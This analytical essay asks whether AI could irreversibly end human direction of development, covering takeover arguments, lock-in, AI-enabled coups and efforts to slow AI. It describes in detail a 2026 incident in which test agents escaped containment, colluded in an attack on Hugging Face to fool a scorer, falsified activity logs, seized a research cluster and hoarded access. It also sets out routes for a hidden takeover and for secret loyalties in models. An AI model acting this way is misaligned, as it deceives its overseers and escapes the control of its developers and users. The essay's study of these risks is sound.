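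The main disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Carlsmith thinks that failures in weaker systems may alert people in time and show them what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to take over and then fail on the first one strong enough, when nobody gets a second try. Engineers do lose some space probes this way, since they can't repair them after launch. But they also land probes successfully, usually after many partial tests, so the comparison doesn't justify near-certainty that the first attempt will fail. How much confidence is reasonable depends on how closely a dangerous system would resemble the ones people have already tested.

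### Why speed matters

An intelligence explosion, or any other rapid rise in capability, would strengthen the argument. Developers would have less time to discover that a safety method had stopped working. One company could get so far ahead that no rival could resist it, as in Bostrom's scenario. And if AI systems were doing most of the research, fewer people would understand what was changing.

But none of Carlsmith's six conditions requires such a rapid rise in capability. If AI improved steadily for twenty years and came to run power grids, military supply lines and the computer security of the companies that make it, systems that turned against their operators would already hold most of the power they needed. Slow progress would give people more chances to notice trouble, but also more time to hand over more control. The takeover could still be sudden, because only the last step would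 have to happen quickly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main account of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To test how well several models could attack software, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

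In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent stuck on one such task left a request for help where other agents could read it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the five days after the request. About 700 of them joined the attack, gaining control of Hugging Face servers and obtaining some private data before the company locked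 them out on 13 July. By 19 July agents had also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Containment had failed weeks before July. Agents in training began leaving one another messages on 12 May and reached the internet two weeks later. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not know how extensively the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

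OpenAI had software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

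### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. The investigators later found that most had attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the test's automated scorer, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

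The agents' motives overlapped. Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The systems found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, so "We should continue." A few refused. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of their own activity records. They did this in small tests aimed at the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people.

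The attack gives some support to the premise that power helps with most goals. In 66 of the 100 cases, the AI systems also found a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details. OpenAI describes agents that stopped considering what would help with their own task and gathered access and information because the group might need them. Nobody had told them to collect that kind of access. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes Hugging Face as a useful shortcut for the agents, not their ultimate target.

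There is mixed evidence for self-preservation, another goal that almost any system is supposed to adopt. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. That counts against the idea that every agent protects itself, but a group whose members will sacrifice themselves is also harder to disrupt.

The incident shows that AI agents can knowingly go beyond their instructions, cooperate on a large scale and get past a leading developer's containment. It does not show a lasting bid for power, because the agents were trying to get a passing score.

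It is unclear how much further the agents might have gone. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out the later capture of OpenAI's research cluster, the episode that most resembles the start of a takeover, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule it out.

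### Later findings

OpenAI then searched about 50 petabytes of data for similar activity. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and it still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it had found. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that, as well as break-ins, the notices covered disruption to online services and other effects on outside websites, including public wiki pages where agents had left messages.

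Meta, Google and Anthropic disclosed incidents too, but traced them to tests that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake, and the model then changed another company's internal systems. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, as SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) describes. These agents did not have to break out of anything, so the cases are weaker evidence about escape, but they show that models from several companies will cause harm outside a test if a mistake makes it possible.

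Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges at least 80 incidents and claims that the company knew of the danger but did not isolate its experimental systems properly. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that affects all large developers. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI has agreed to let METR and three other outside groups examine its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide unwanted behaviour, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance.

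### Does intelligence bring power?

A common objection to the takeover argument is that intelligence does not readily turn into power. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and even a brilliant plan needs money, materials and people willing to carry it out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace points out that humans came to dominate other animals partly by sharing what they learned and working together over many generations, not through individual intelligence alone.

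This is a good objection to stories in which a single machine outwits the world, but it is less convincing against thousands of copies that can share everything they learn within minutes, as the agents did in July. AI systems also wouldn't have to start with nothing, because people will give them bank accounts, machinery and passwords to do their jobs. Still, a takeover would have to survive people's attempts to cut off that access. The agents at Hugging Face gained only access to computers, and they lost it when the company cancelled their credentials.

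In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, suggests how AI systems might take control. Agents could establish a hidden presence inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. They could then recruit each new, more capable model. As the company delegated more of its work to AI, the group would gain control of the development of future systems, which governments and armies might by then depend on. Cotra writes that, starting from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to establish such a hidden presence within six months.

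Cotra's route has the advantage of not requiring a miraculous weapon, since the company and its customers would supply the power themselves. But the group would have to stay hidden at every stage, perhaps for years, and the agents of 2026 were not discreet. In early July their traffic crashed the server they were using to communicate. The "50%" is also Cotra's impression of how far the agents' behaviour has moved, not a probability.

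### Would rival systems stop a takeover?

Another objection is that if several companies have AI of similar strength, a system that tries to seize power will meet resistance from the other systems and from the people they serve.

The July attack is discouraging on this point. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before it began, over 90 per cent joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting people, and none did. But about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one model, and the rest ran on another model from the same company. The result shows that copies of a model are poor guards of one another. A competitor's model, trained differently and instructed to watch for misconduct, might do much better. Some of the agents that considered reporting noted that they had nobody to report to, which developers can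 change.

Even a stable balance between AI systems might not protect people. In the late nineteenth century, European empires checked one another's ambitions while dividing Africa among themselves. Rival systems would preserve human control only if at least some powerful ones stayed on people's side, so this objection depends on training having made them do so.

### Might the learned goals be harmless?

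Training may work better than the argument assumes. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then reward them for being helpful and honest. Some writers argue that AI is dangerous because far more possible goals are harmful than harmless. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't work. Among networks that fit their training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, but training regularly finds the ones that succeed.

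Their reply defeats the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training produces the right goals. An OpenAI training run that contributed to the research model unintentionally rewarded cheating, which became increasingly elaborate. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that using ordinary methods to train advanced systems with goals would produce one that behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

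The July agents don't fit that description. Cotra concedes that they were not trying hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. A reader commented under her essay that the systems were trying very hard to finish a task, and that hiding information or influencing the scorer helped. This explanation is simpler than rogue ambition and seems to fit the case better. It suggests that the agents' goals were shallow and tied to the test.

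But shallow goals are reassuring mainly when tasks are short. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no use for its access once the test is over. An agent with an equally narrow goal, such as keeping a company profitable for ten years, would have a reason to hold on to money, computers and passwords throughout, and to resist anyone who tried to take them away. OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible and trains them to stay within their permissions on long tasks. Tests can show whether models do this while someone is checking, but it is much harder to find out what they would do if they expected to get away with more.

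## What would make the change irreversible?

Neither the speed of an AI takeover nor the harm it did would show whether it was permanent. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was sudden and terrible, but the French had their own government back four years later. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and few people would have noticed much change within a lifetime, but populations eventually grew too large to return to living off wild plants and game. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about individual AI systems: a process that runs for years may stay under tight control, while one brief action could have lasting consequences.

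AI could make a change practically irreversible by killing everyone, or by leaving people alive without the knowledge, power or wish to go back.

### Extinction

Extinction would end human-centred development in every sense. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill disputes the view that preventing extinction is the only reliable way to improve the very distant future because the effects of everything else will "wash out". He denies that extinction is a special case, since another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would evolve to be intelligent enough to build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On these figures, human extinction would leave the region without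 a later civilisation only about a quarter of the time.

The odds are guesses, but they matter little here because a civilisation built by the descendants of raccoons would not put people back in charge. MacAskill's remark about AI is more relevant. AI systems that killed everybody would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, using the factories and power stations people left behind. They might not need to kill anyone to stay in control, but killing everyone would remove the group most likely to challenge them.

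### Systems that people can no longer run

Suppose AI runs a country's power grid, and the country would need 20,000 engineers to run it without AI. If 500 retired engineers still know how, and everyone who knows trains two others a year, the country will have enough engineers within four years. If no one alive knows how, people would have to relearn the work from manuals and by trial and error, which might take decades. In either case, if the AI keeps the grid going in the meantime, or teaches the trainees itself, people can take over whenever they are ready. But if the AI stops, the cities will run out of clean water within days, long before enough engineers could be trained.

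Dependence therefore makes a reversal expensive, but rules it out only if the machines fail or refuse to cooperate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines government around 2049, argues that the expense alone may be enough to prevent a reversal. Once the human ability to run institutions falls below a critical level, rebuilding it has to compete for money with AI systems that already do the job. Few politicians would propose paying for years of training for officials who would at first be slower than the machines and make more mistakes. But a population that badly wanted human officials could still pay for them, so the paper has described a change that is unlikely to be reversed rather than an irreversible one.

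Removing AI one system at a time can also fail because institutions depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an institution's reliance can sustain an AI process even if no single model runs continuously or has any desire for self-preservation. If a ministry switched off the AI system that paid pensions, its staff would soon start another, because millions of pensioners would be waiting for their money.

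### The power to enforce a reversal

In March 1920, soldiers opposed to the German republic occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Workers went on strike, trains and electricity stopped, many civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the coup collapsed in four days.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that resistance like this would be ineffective if AI did all the economic and military work. Large undertakings have so far needed many people, who had to find them at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million today. Someone with a large enough AI workforce could carry out projects on that scale without having to persuade people to take part.

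In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him personally, regardless of the law. People inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve the customer. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into other people's computers.

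Secret loyalties matter most for irreversibility because they could outlast the AI systems that first had them. If a company uses a secretly loyal model to help build the next one, that model can pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army might buy systems several generations removed from the original, test them carefully and find nothing wrong. By then, the people these systems secretly serve could control the force needed to remove them from power.

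Nobody has yet taken any of these possible routes. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that armies may be cautious about autonomous weapons. It also points out that seizing one government falls far short of controlling everything. Other countries could shelter opponents or go to war, as they did against Nazi Germany. A coup would be much harder to reverse if its leaders became far stronger than every foreign power, or if nobody abroad wanted to remove them.

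### Permanent rule by a few people

If a dictator used AI to make his rule permanent, nobody else could undo it. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that can persist for a very long time, though a human would still be in charge. It would count as a break with human-centred development because nearly everyone would have lost their say. But a living dictator might change his mind or quarrel with his allies, giving the rest of humanity an opening that an AI-run state might never offer.

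Human direction could also end without lock-in. AI systems might take control and then keep changing their goals and fighting one another, with people too weak to take part. And some kinds of lock-in would protect human direction. A country could have its AI systems enforce a constitution that guarantees fair elections and leaves everything else to the voters.

A dictatorship might turn into rule by machines when the dictator dies. If his AI systems kept enforcing his instructions, the state would still be following a human's wishes, but no living person could change them.

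### How AI could preserve a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the fullest argument that something like this is possible. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but does not require superintelligence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build one.

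The institution first needs an exact record of its goal. Written laws leave gaps. The Bible, for instance, records too little of its writers' thinking for anyone to work out what they would have said about modern technology. An AI system could instead discuss a huge number of difficult cases with the institution's founders, and the institution could then store the whole system. When a new problem came up, officials could start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

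Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of error, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The same method protects calculations. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many copies as one of a million. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to keep some on other continents.

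A perfect record of the goal does not stop the goal from changing in use. An AI system that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goal, as happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version. It could have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, it could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and take a majority vote.

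If one argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could block their access to it. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress to prevent anything its founders had not considered from arising. This would make stability easier to achieve, but the rulers would have to be content with stagnation.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If AI soldiers, police and engineers all shared its goal, no essential group could desert it. AI could also make mass surveillance affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so the same power could cost between three cents and $1.70 an hour by 2032. A rich state could then afford to have an AI system watch every citizen all day, although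 they think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Toby Ord estimates the risk of extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as the present one would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A machine civilisation should do better, because it could not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from a volcano or asteroid blocked out the sun.

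Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI systems would reliably keep to the goal. They are right to doubt this more, because engineers already know how to copy data without errors, but no one knows how to give an advanced AI system a complex goal and verify that it has learned it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task, though the company's requirements for them were far simpler than a constitution.

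### Losing the wish to go back

A regime would not need to watch its citizens if they never wanted to rebel. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably support its ruler sincerely, because most citizens would be AI systems that the regime had designed to do so. With advances in biology, the regime might choose its human citizens' preferences too.

He fears that this could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take up better ideas. If morality advances in the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress. Adults might also learn to alter their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove his loyalty by making it permanent.

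All this depends on technology that does not exist, but a milder version could begin with present systems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a cycle in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that nobody intended and that suits most groups, or even all of them, badly. For example, a school might mark essays with an AI system trained on essays that received high marks. Its pupils would learn to write what the system rewards, and the next system would be trained on their work.

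The cycle may become harder to escape the longer it runs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* similarly warns that government systems could preserve the values of 2026 after people's views have changed. Still, people who notice the mismatch can retrain or replace a model. Doing so becomes difficult only if they have come to share the model's values, or if they no longer control the institutions that use it.

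### From ten years to ten thousand

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because a society's course can be fixed even when its rulers could change it but never will. He focuses on events that could easily have gone another way and whose effects would last for a large part of civilisation's future. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good that future will be, and thinks extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of that third.

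A regime could become permanent by repeatedly extending its rule. For example, a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

Whether the process lasts forever depends on how the risk of falling changes from one stage to the next. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every stage, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages. Ten stages would take more than 10,000 years, longer than any state has lasted, but the government would eventually fall if the risk stayed at 10 per cent. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about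 81 per cent. To have a chance of lasting forever, a government therefore has to become safer with each stage as well as plan further ahead.

MacAskill's own example shows that lasting influence might not require complete control. The American founders wrote a constitution whose liberal values have lasted, in a modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States led the world in AI and built those values into lasting institutions, the founders would have influenced the distant future without foreseeing any of it. But the constitution has survived partly because it provides for amendments, and it took a civil war to end slavery. The founders largely passed on a way of making changes, which is the opposite of what a dictator would want to preserve.

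### Would regimes still decay?

No regime has come close to lasting a million years, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would change this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he argues that immortality alone would not give an agent stable values or control of the world. His examples are firms, cities and nations, which can last indefinitely but whose values change, and software, which does not age but "consistently rots".

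The evidence on dictators partly supports him. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, because most lose power in some other way first. Ending ageing would therefore do little for a ruler whose generals could still overthrow him. The case for lock-in is that AI could remove that threat too, since generals would no longer command human troops who might follow them.

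Software is a less convincing example. An old program usually stops working because the computers and other programs around it have changed, even though its own code has not. An AI institution could update its methods and use the stored original to check that its goal had not changed. This would work only if the check were reliable, and verifying an AI system's goals is an unsolved problem.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are so complex and largely implicit that no one can write them as a mathematical function. This rules out storing a ruler's values as a formula, but not storing a mind that has learned them. The paper holds that language models have picked up people's implicit values from text. The argument is a stronger objection to the safeguards, because supervisors will struggle to detect a small change in values that nobody can state exactly.

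AI systems might also reject the values their makers gave them. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced systems will treat imposed rules as external constraints, pretend to believe in them, and look for ways around them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues nearly the opposite, that AI has no drive of its own and gets its goals from its users. In that case, a dictator's AI systems would have no reason of their own to turn on him. If *Against Coercion* is right, his rule would be insecure, but its collapse would leave the AI systems in charge and would not benefit ordinary people. Finnveden and colleagues also expect a world of misaligned AI, rather than a return to normal politics, if nobody solves the alignment problem.

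Rivals are a more familiar cause of decay. Hanson thinks that only a very sudden intelligence explosion could let one power dominate the world. MacAskill replies that a small lead could become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. If AI capability doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead always has AI twice as capable as its rivals'. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's AI 64 times as capable. His argument depends on AI research accelerating strongly and on rivals being unable to steal or copy what the leader has built.

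A stable order might not need one dominant power, though. MacAskill imagines a world where defence is so much easier than attack that every government keeps its territory indefinitely. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found ways to beat them, but he thinks the distances between stars might protect settlers permanently. On Earth, countries could use AI to enforce treaties that nobody can abandon, provided each could verify what the others' AI would do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a government could bind itself to retaliate after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would also hurt its own people. Rulers who made that commitment could deter foreigners from coming to help their subjects.

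Competition might settle the world's values without any ruler. Hanson points out that the fittest values could become the most common by outcompeting the alternatives, which would leave people with no one to overthrow. He expects this to happen more slowly than lock-in by a central authority, and warns that a government strong enough to prevent bad values from winning could itself become a permanent power.

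Unforeseen events could still undo the change. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security, because a single attack might disable systems everywhere in a centralised world. Keeping many copies of a system protects an institution from accidents, but the copies share the same flaws, so an opponent who found the right flaw could defeat them all.

MacAskill argues that past instability does not rule out lock-in. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles. If the world has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of entering a permanent state, the chance that it has done so is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if permanent states are possible. The argument also applies equally to good permanent states, and is no reason to expect one this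 century.

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he named lock-in as a weak point of his own case. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Karnofsky, 2021), he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The argument has since become more detailed, but it still depends on AI that can replace every essential worker, a reliable way to give it goals, and a power or alliance that nobody can defeat. Immortal rulers, designed citizens and fortified star systems are further assumptions that lock-in does not require.

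### Three possible ways back

Suppose a generation born in 2080 wants to restore human-centred development. What it needs depends on what its parents and grandparents gave up:

| Requirement | Mass automation with working elections | AI-run state | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want a reversal | A majority of voters who know who really makes decisions | A movement that can form despite surveillance, and perhaps despite values the state chose for its members | None left |
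| Knowledge | Trained staff, or machines that keep working during the changeover | The same, without the state's help | No one to use it |
| Power | Police, soldiers and machines that obey the winners of an election | A stronger foreign power, a flaw in the state's systems, or a rule that makes the systems hand back control | No one to hold it |

Mass automation is the easiest change to reverse, even if almost nobody works. Voters could require human officials, break up AI companies or take over their machines. This would take money and patience, since people might have to relearn many jobs. The danger is that elections could continue without deciding much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined candidates competing over who could offer the nicest handouts while a few oligarchs chose the country's foreign policy and investments.

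Whether elections still work depends on whether the machines would obey a government that their owners had opposed. If they would, people could undo even very deep dependence on them. Otherwise, the country would already be much closer to an AI-run state, and voters might discover this only after electing someone who tried to change things.

In an AI-run state, where no human can overrule the systems, people would need outside help, luck or permission to regain power. The systems might include a rule that returns power to people after a fixed period or a popular vote, and reversal would be easy if they followed it. Without such a rule, people would have to find a weakness in systems that had spent decades looking for their own weaknesses. Reversal would then be very unlikely, but it would be impossible only if the arguments for lock-in were right about every kind of decay.

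If humans went extinct, no later generation could reverse it. AI systems that had kept human DNA might one day grow new people from it, but those people would exist only because the systems had decided to create them, and they would live in a world they did not control.

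## Can societies slow or redirect it?

If a break would be nearly impossible to reverse, people's best chance is to prevent or redirect it beforehand. That chance is poor if the break would follow from research and engineering alone, and better if it would depend on choices. Researchers might produce AI that can do most intellectual work, the first condition for a break, without asking anyone else. But people would lose their directing role only if firms, armies and governments then handed over their decisions to it, or if developers lost control of it. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable therefore has to argue that nearly everyone with a choice will choose the same way.

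### The case for inevitability

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time without either man. Several AI companies now work from the same published research, and an idea that one of them keeps secret will probably occur to another. Repeating old achievements also takes less compute over time. The compute needed to match GPT-2, for example, has fallen 700-fold. A rule that needs to cover only a handful of companies today might have to cover thousands within ten years.

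The gains are also large enough that someone will want them. Vernor Vinge thought that banning AI would hand the advantage to a rival. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that he first made this argument in his 1993 paper. Ten years earlier he had been more certain that the singularity would come than how, and he had called the technical process unimportant. The appeal to competition supplied the missing explanation by claiming that people would stop at nothing to be first.

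Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many historians of technology reject it because, when they study an invention closely, they find people arguing and changing their minds. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe accepted this, but argued that military and economic competition then selects among the results. States and firms that choose less effective tools lose wars or customers, and the survivors come to resemble one another. Across continents and centuries, technology can therefore seem to spread regardless of anyone's choices, even though choices are visible in any single laboratory.

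From the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers restricted gun-making and most contact with foreigners. They could do this for over two hundred years because no stronger power threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had a railway and a conscript army within twenty years. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore only as strong as the competition driving it, and the case for inevitability is strongest if nobody can limit the competition over AI.

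### A belief that helps to make itself true

Fisher and Severini of Georgetown University argue that confidence in a transformation by AI depends on beliefs about history that technical expertise can't settle. Anyone certain of it must also be certain that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They also criticise sceptics who simply prefer a different curve. Theodore Modis, who holds that growth always levels off, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s. He expected use to settle at about 72 per cent, a figure he offered only as an illustration, but it is now around 92 per cent in the United States.

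More importantly, Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. In 2021 Sam Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable". A company that believes this has a strong reason to try to get there first, and its haste makes the race look more real to everyone else.

This is a good argument against certainty, but it offers less hope of ending the race than it seems. A company that stops believing in the race does not stop its rivals, so many people would have to change their minds at about the same time. The paper also dates from January 2025, and AI companies have since found many more paying customers. Competition for those customers would continue even if nobody expected AGI.

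Redirecting AI may not require slowing it. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, attributes a drift towards uncaring automation partly to the habit of measuring productivity by how fast a task gets done, without considering whether people become more capable. Buyers and governments could change that habit without slowing research, but they would still have to deal with firms that save money by ignoring them.

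### Cloned babies, Concorde and nuclear power

People have declined to use technologies they could have built. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in 2005, in a non-binding declaration that passed on a split vote. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by the same basic method in 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

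Countries gave up very little by not cloning humans. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other, so no army or company stood to gain. Individuals can still break such a norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. His experiment did not put others under competitive pressure to do the same.

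The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land two years later because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 entered airline service, and the two governments never recovered what they had spent, so Americans lost almost nothing by staying out. Air forces kept their supersonic planes because speed could decide a battle. In 2025, when new companies wanted to build supersonic airliners, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

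Giving up nuclear power was a bigger sacrifice. Austria built a nuclear power station, but in 1978 its voters narrowly decided never to switch it on. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, and Danish firms became leaders in wind turbines, which now supply over half of the country's electricity. This is one of the clearest historical cases of a society redirecting a technology. These decisions did not stop France or China from building reactors, but they did not need to, because a country can do without nuclear power however many reactors other countries have.

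AI lacks most of what made these restraints last. The expected gains are enormous, there is no obvious substitute, and armies want the technology. A country that gave up AI would still be exposed to its rivals' AI. Opponents of cloning could also point to a clear line, the birth of a cloned baby, whereas AI becomes more capable gradually.

Like nuclear power, the most advanced AI depends on physical infrastructure that governments can inspect. Training it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspection may become harder once better algorithms reduce the amount of compute needed.

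Arms control is a closer precedent for rivals who distrust one another. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated nearly 2,700 of them in under four years, and each kept inspectors at the gate of a factory in the other's country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it. AI is harder to inspect than missiles but easier than biological weapons. Inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles, but the same chips can be used to run a model for customers or to train its successor, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

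### The letter and the pauses of 2026

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the pace of automated AI research. More than 1,200 people had soon signed. The signatories wanted a way to slow this research later, and Fortune (2026) quotes them admitting that the world does not yet have one. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

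In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it was still unclear whether this pause had ended when OpenAI looked back on it at the end of November.

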